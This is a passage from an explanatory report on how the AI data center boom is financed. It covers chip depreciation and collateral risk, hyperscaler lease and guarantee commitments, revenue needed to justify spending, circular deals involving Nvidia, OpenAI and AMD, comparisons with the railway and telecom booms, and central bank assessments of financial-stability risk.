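When a neocloud has weak credit, its lenders often ask a stronger company to guarantee the rent, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026). By Cape Fear's count, Alphabet had provided $43.8 billion of such credit backstops to data center vehicles by mid-2026.

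### How long do the chips keep their value?

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it. If a company buys $60 billion of chips and expects them to last six years, it records $10 billion of depreciation a year. If it expects them to last three years, it records $20 billion a year, which lowers its profit by $10 billion in each of those three years. Meta moved to an estimate of five and a half years in 2025, while Alphabet uses six. Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

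Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that technology companies depreciate their chips over too many years, because Nvidia releases better ones every year or two. He estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

A common argument is that older chips still earn money because plenty of AI work doesn't need the newest ones. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the same month that its chips from 2020 were fully rented, and that a batch of Nvidia's H100s (a 2022 model) had been rented again at 95% of the original price when a contract ended. Intrator has an interest in saying so, but signed contracts are better evidence than a product schedule. However, these contracts reflect a time of shortage, and rental prices could fall a long way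 once the chips hyperscalers are buying now are all running. Cleary Gottlieb gives an average life of about seven years but notes that some people think it could be as short as three.

Even if the accounting is right, lenders can have a problem because a chip might run usefully for six years and still lose 40% of its resale value each year, as buyers can get a much better new one for the same money. Van Nieuwerburgh similarly notes that aircraft, which lenders have long accepted as collateral, last longer than chips and become obsolete more slowly.

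Suppose a lender advances $70 against $100 of chips, and the borrower repays $14 of principal each year for five years.

| End of year | Loan outstanding | Chips, losing 20% a year | Chips, losing 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $56 | $80 | $60 |
| 2 | $42 | $64 | $36 |
| 3 | $28 | $51 | $22 |
| 4 | $14 | $41 | $13 |
| 5 | $0 | $33 | $8 |

If the chips lose 20% of their remaining value a year, they are always worth more than the loan balance. If they lose 40%, they are worth less than the balance after years two, three and four. At that rate, a lender that seized the chips after year three would recover at most $22 of the $28 it was owed, before selling costs.

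The real loss would probably be larger, because a customer is most likely to stop paying when AI demand is weak, and other owners would then be selling chips too. But if the customer keeps paying, the lender gets all its money back even if the chips become worthless. So the lender depends mainly on the customer's contract, which needs to last at least as long as the loan.

Chipmakers often guarantee the residual value of chips used as collateral, according to Yicai's summary of the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report. This protects the lender against a fall in chip prices, but only if the chipmaker can still pay when prices fall.

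### Three trillion dollars of promises

The Fed counted these commitments at seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Lichtenberg reports that it found more than $1 trillion of signed leases that haven't begun, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees. The companies' recorded debt is much smaller, and Fed governor Michael Barr expected it to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026.

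Cape Fear tried to rebuild the total from company filings for mid-2026:

| Commitment | Amount | Largest single company |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their maximum | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51 billion |

Guarantees like Meta's at Hyperion make up about 4% of the $3 trillion total, or 7% including Nvidia's $105 billion from August. Most of the total is rent and orders that the companies expect to pay in the normal course of business.

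The $3 trillion and the $800 billion can't be added together and called debt, because the $3 trillion is undiscounted. A dollar due in 2045 counts the same as a dollar due tomorrow. Rent of $1 billion a year for 20 years adds $20 billion to the total, but at 6% interest a company could cover it with about $11.5 billion today. Debt figures, by contrast, leave out future interest, so a $10 billion bond at 6% counts as $10 billion even though the company will pay another $12 billion of interest over 20 years.

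The companies also receive goods and services under these contracts. Alphabet's $707 billion includes energy and content as well as equipment, and Nvidia's $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments is largely for products that it expects to sell. The companies may never have to pay out on their guarantees. The total may also count some spending twice. If Alphabet orders chips from Broadcom, and Broadcom orders parts to make them, both orders could be included. Adding the debts of vehicles like Beignet would increase the double counting, because the total already includes the rent that repays those debts.

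The commitments still affect a company's ability to pay its debts. A company can't easily cancel a 15-year lease or a take-or-pay contract, as it could a data center it hasn't started. If AI revenue is lower than expected, the company will have less cash to cover both these payments and the interest on its bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh argues in his September draft that the vehicles "transform rather than eliminate risk".

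## Is the borrowing a bubble, and who would lose if AI revenue fell short?

People who call the AI boom a bubble may mean that technology shares are overpriced, that companies are building more data centers than customers will pay for, or that the debt could spread losses through the financial system. The case that shares are overpriced is the strongest. Overbuilding is hard to show while AI chips are scarce, but revenue would have to grow several times over to justify the current pace of construction. A banking crisis looks unlikely so far. If revenue fell short, shareholders and lenders to the weaker companies would probably lose the most.

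One of these claims can be true without the others. Technology shares crashed after 2000, for example, without bringing down the American banking system.

### Are shares too expensive?

According to Yicai, the Federal Reserve found in November 2026 that the S&P 500's price-to-earnings ratio was above its historical median and that investors were accepting an unusually small extra return for owning shares instead of government bonds. TechCentral.ie's *ECB warns that AI boom could lead to global stock market crash* (2026) reports that ECB researchers had already suggested in August that a correction was likely.

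Share prices fell relative to forecast earnings over the past year because the forecasts rose faster than prices did. This is reassuring only if the forecasts are right, and the November edition of the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) calls expectations for AI-related firms "very ambitious".

Lenders seem less excited than shareholders. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) noted in *Financing the AI boom* that share prices reflected far more optimism than debt pricing did. Some of that gap is normal, since shareholders gain more the better a company does, while lenders at best get their money back with interest.

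A crash in shares could hurt the economy even if no borrower defaulted. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute who thinks the market looks "bubbly", says households that own shares would spend less and companies would order fewer chips and buildings. The loss of orders could be large. Van Nieuwerburgh attributes essentially all US economic growth in the last quarter of 2025 to AI infrastructure, though that probably overstates its importance, since the United States imports much of the equipment and imports don't add to GDP.

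### Can AI revenue cover the cost?

For now, AI is using resources faster than it generates returns, according to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. This is normal early in a construction boom, so the harder question is how much revenue would eventually be enough.

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, popularized a quick estimate of the revenue needed to justify spending on AI data centers. He doubled Nvidia's yearly data center sales to include buildings, power and other costs, then doubled the result so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin. This gave $200 billion in 2023 and $600 billion in 2024.

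| Year of estimate | Nvidia data center sales, yearly rate | Data center cost | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| 2024 | $150 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| 2025 | $205 billion | $410 billion | $820 billion |
| 2026 | not used | $730 billion | $1.46 trillion |

The last two rows extend Cahn's method. The 2025 row starts from Nvidia's data center sales in the quarter to October, $51.2 billion, multiplied by four. The 2026 row starts from the planned capex of the four largest hyperscalers, because Nvidia's sales don't include the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use.

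The $1.46 trillion is better read as what the companies must earn over the working life of one year's purchases, rather than in a single year. Over six years, that is about $243 billion a year. Half of this is the margin of the companies that rent the chips, so the hyperscalers would need about $122 billion a year to recover their 2026 spending, before interest and electricity.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI said it was taking in about $2 billion a month, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, said its revenue had passed a yearly rate of $30 billion. Together they were making about $54 billion a year, less than a quarter of the $243 billion, and that revenue also has to cover chips bought in earlier years. But the real shortfall could be much smaller, because this comparison leaves out growth since the spring, other AI products, and the extra advertising that AI helps Meta and Google sell.

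JPMorgan's strategists estimated in November 2025 that investors would need about $650 billion a year in revenue, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return on AI spending through 2030. This looks low, because a 10% return on $5 trillion, the bank's estimate of the total cost, is already $500 billion a year. That leaves $150 billion a year for electricity, staff and new chips. If equipment makes up 55% of the cost, as in Morgan Stanley's forecast, replacing it every six years would cost about $460 billion a year. The estimate works only if equipment gets much cheaper or if the bank calculated the return on less than the full $5 trillion.

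Hyperscalers' earnings are the optimists' best evidence. By Brill's count, their yearly EBITDA has grown by $323 billion since the end of 2024, nearly as much as their debt has. Their capex for 2025 and 2026, spread over six years, comes to about $190 billion a year, so the added earnings more than cover the depreciation. Brill also cites a projection that EBITDA will grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, which would more than double it.

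However, some of that growth comes from advertising, retail and older cloud services, so it shows that the companies can afford the data centers, but not that AI revenue is covering the cost. If capex stayed at $730 billion a year, annual depreciation would also keep rising until it reached $730 billion after six years, so earnings have to keep growing even if spending stops growing.

### How much has OpenAI promised to spend?

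OpenAI is the most important customer here because so much of the borrowing depends on its payments. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and said he expected annualized revenue to end the year above $20 billion. Spread evenly, the commitments came to $175 billion a year, almost nine times that revenue rate. They included computing contracts worth about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon.

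That month, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a government "backstop" could make it cheaper to borrow money for chips. Friar backed away from the word within hours. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, and Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

In October, however, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. A tax credit would also cost taxpayers money, but it wouldn't make them responsible for the debts if OpenAI failed.

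In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing costs through 2030. The earlier figure of $1.4 trillion covered a longer period, which explains part of the drop. Spread evenly, it would have come to about $875 billion over five years, so the cut is about a third, or less if OpenAI had planned to spend more in the later years.

Even the smaller figure averages $120 billion a year, about five times what OpenAI was earning that spring. OpenAI's contract with Oracle doesn't seem to have shrunk. S&P's estimate of OpenAI's share of Oracle's contracts implies that OpenAI still had about $320 billion to pay in the summer of 2026.

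### Do circular deals inflate demand?

In circular financing, a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys from it.

Nvidia signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The companies never completed that deal. In early 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares as part of a larger funding round. In August, it guaranteed up to $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio campus. The guarantee supports the same customer without requiring cash up front.

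Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing power, and Oracle buys Nvidia chips to provide it. Some of this capacity is running, but most of OpenAI's contract with Oracle, $320 billion, has yet to be fulfilled.

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy chips with a total capacity of 6 gigawatts from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages, as it buys chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, all the shares together would be worth $96 billion. The agreement was binding from the start, but the companies scheduled the first gigawatt for the second half of 2026.

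Supporters see these deals as ordinary vendor finance. Makers of cars and aircraft engines have long helped customers pay, and a supplier often knows better than a bank what the equipment is worth. When a supplier buys shares in a customer, it also doesn't add to the customer's debt. Supporters argue that it matters little who supplied the customer's first few billion dollars if people are paying to use the chips.

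The ECB objects that a company's reported demand then depends partly on its own financing decisions. The bank thinks this inflates the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the cloud provider, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $2.5 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of profit, and records its stake in the lab at $10 billion. If the lab fails, the chipmaker has really lost only the $2.5 billion it spent making the chips. But if investors valued that profit at 20 times earnings, they had added $150 billion to the chipmaker's market value.

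By this reasoning, circular investments are riskier for shareholders than for lenders. Guarantees can be worse. Nvidia has guaranteed rent at the Ohio campus, so it could end up paying for buildings it never sold.

Profits can also rise without any sale. The ECB notes that Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in Anthropic and report gains when its valuation goes up. Those gains bring in no cash to repay bonds, and EBITDA normally excludes them.

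$30 billion is about 15% of Nvidia's annual data center sales at the late 2025 rate, which is significant but too little to account for most of the demand. The share is probably higher for sales to OpenAI and to neoclouds, and Nvidia also owns part of CoreWeave.

### How does this compare with telecom and the railways?

Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that spending on American railroads equaled about 2.4% of GDP a year from 1865 to 1890, and spending on telecom about 0.8% from 1996 to 2003. In March 2026 he projected 2.8% for AI from 2025 to 2032. That projection includes data centers that developers have only announced or planned, and they may not build them all. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports that his later paper raises the projection to 3.63%, or $10.3 trillion in total.

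The British railway boom of the 1840s was briefly larger, peaking at around 7% of national income in 1847. Lenders fared very differently when the railway and telecom booms ended.

| | British railways, 1840s | US telecom, late 1990s | AI data centers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | Usually at most a quarter of the money, by law | Heavy, much of it high-yield bonds | About a third of recent hyperscaler capex, and around 90% at Hyperion |
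| Idle capacity | Companies never built about a third of the approved lines | Under 5% of fiber in use after the crash, by common estimates | Little so far |
| Life of the main asset | Many decades | Decades | About six years for chips, decades for buildings |
| Who lost | Mostly shareholders | Shareholders, bondholders and equipment makers | Not yet known |

(The "about a third" compares the $365 billion of added debt with roughly $1 trillion of capex since the start of 2025. It leaves out debt in separate vehicles.)

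Railway shareholders often paid a small deposit and owed the rest when the company asked for it, so many had to find more money while prices were falling. They bore most of the losses because the companies had borrowed relatively little. In telecom, large borrowers such as WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. Suppliers suffered too. The telephone equipment maker Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion of financing, and some could not pay.

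Federal Reserve economists also make the telecom comparison. According to Yicai, they expect the pace of AI investment to pass that of the 1990s soon, but they note that strong cash flows reduced hyperscalers' need to borrow, at least until 2026. That difference holds for Microsoft and Alphabet but is much weaker for CoreWeave or Oracle, which look more like the telecom companies.

An AI bust could be more wasteful than the fiber bust because unused chips lose most of their value within a few years. Unused fiber stayed usable until video and other internet traffic grew enough to use it. But an AI glut would also end sooner, because hyperscalers could stop replacing old chips and let capacity shrink.

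### Who holds the risk?

Owners of rented data centers could face losses early. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that if demand is weak, hyperscalers might move work out of leased space and into the many buildings they own. A long lease or a guarantee like Meta's would protect the owner's lenders, but only while the company behind it could pay.

High-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private lenders hold most of the riskier debt, according to Lichtenberg's account of the Fed's November report. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of AI exposure. That figure includes business with the strongest technology companies and with electric utilities, so it isn't a forecast of losses. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the Fed still considers the banking system sound and covers these exposures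 in its yearly stress test.

Some lenders may also be getting careless. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early evidence from Gete and Mercader that lenders are making data center mortgages to sell them on. A lender that plans to sell a loan has less reason to check whether the borrower can repay it.

In May 2026, the ECB modeled a severe shock to private credit, the source that Morgan Stanley expected to fill most of the financing gap. The scenario starts with losses on private credit itself, adds losses on loans to software companies, and ends with a wider fall in markets, according to Insurance Journal's *Private Credit Losses May Hit Insurers More Than Banks, ECB Says* (2026). The estimates for the euro area come from Asia Business Daily's *ECB: "AI Investment Boom Could Heighten Financial Risks in the Eurozone"*:

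| Euro area investors | Estimated loss, as a share of total assets |
|---|---|
| Pension funds | 5–6% |
| Insurers | about 4% |
| Banks | limited |

Banks lose little because private credit funds must repay them before paying their own investors. A 4% loss is serious for insurers. If an insurer has $100 of assets and owes its policyholders $90, losing $4 would use up 40% of the $10 that protects them. In the scenario, direct losses on private credit were limited, and most of the danger came from falling prices elsewhere. The scenario covers private credit in general, so it is only a rough guide to an AI bust.

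### How worried are the authorities?

Officials have become more worried as borrowing has grown. In October 2025, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought an AI bust was unlikely to cause a financial crisis because companies weren't paying for the boom with debt. That reason is much weaker now that they are borrowing more. The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that lending to AI companies would increase the damage from a fall in asset prices. It expected AI infrastructure spending to total about $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside finance, mostly debt.

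The following month, Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS still thought risks to financial stability "appear moderate". In March, Van Nieuwerburgh said it was premature to see a systemic risk like those of past credit booms.

By November, the ECB was making direct comparisons with the dot-com and subprime bubbles. Six of its economists listed similarities with 2008, including debt-like promises kept off the balance sheet and loans that outlast the assets they paid for. Lichtenberg compares the off-balance-sheet promises with those of Citigroup, which had to take $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet vehicles back onto its books in December 2007.

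Citigroup's vehicles relied on short-term debt and ran into trouble when investors stopped renewing it, while Hyperion's bonds don't mature until 2049. The ECB accordingly describes a slow process in which disappointing earnings push debt onto the technology companies' balance sheets and their credit ratings fall. A faster crisis would more likely start with construction loans or with investment funds that let people withdraw their money. Fed governor Michael Barr warned that it is "hard to know where risk resides", which could make frightened investors sell more widely than they need to.

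Neither central bank has found serious damage yet. The ECB says euro area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, although they could suffer through their links with other lenders. ECB president Lagarde (2026) wrote in a November 6 letter to members of the European Parliament that heavy bond sales had raised the hyperscalers' own borrowing costs but had only small, temporary effects on similar companies' bonds. She added that AI borrowing was still at an early stage.

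Market participants sound more alarmed than the officials. In a New York Fed survey in September and October 2026, 20 of 23 respondents (87%) named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 10 of 20 (50%) in the spring. The Fed says the answers don't represent its own view. Respondents' worries included cyberattacks and a slowdown in AI earnings as well as complex financing, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026).
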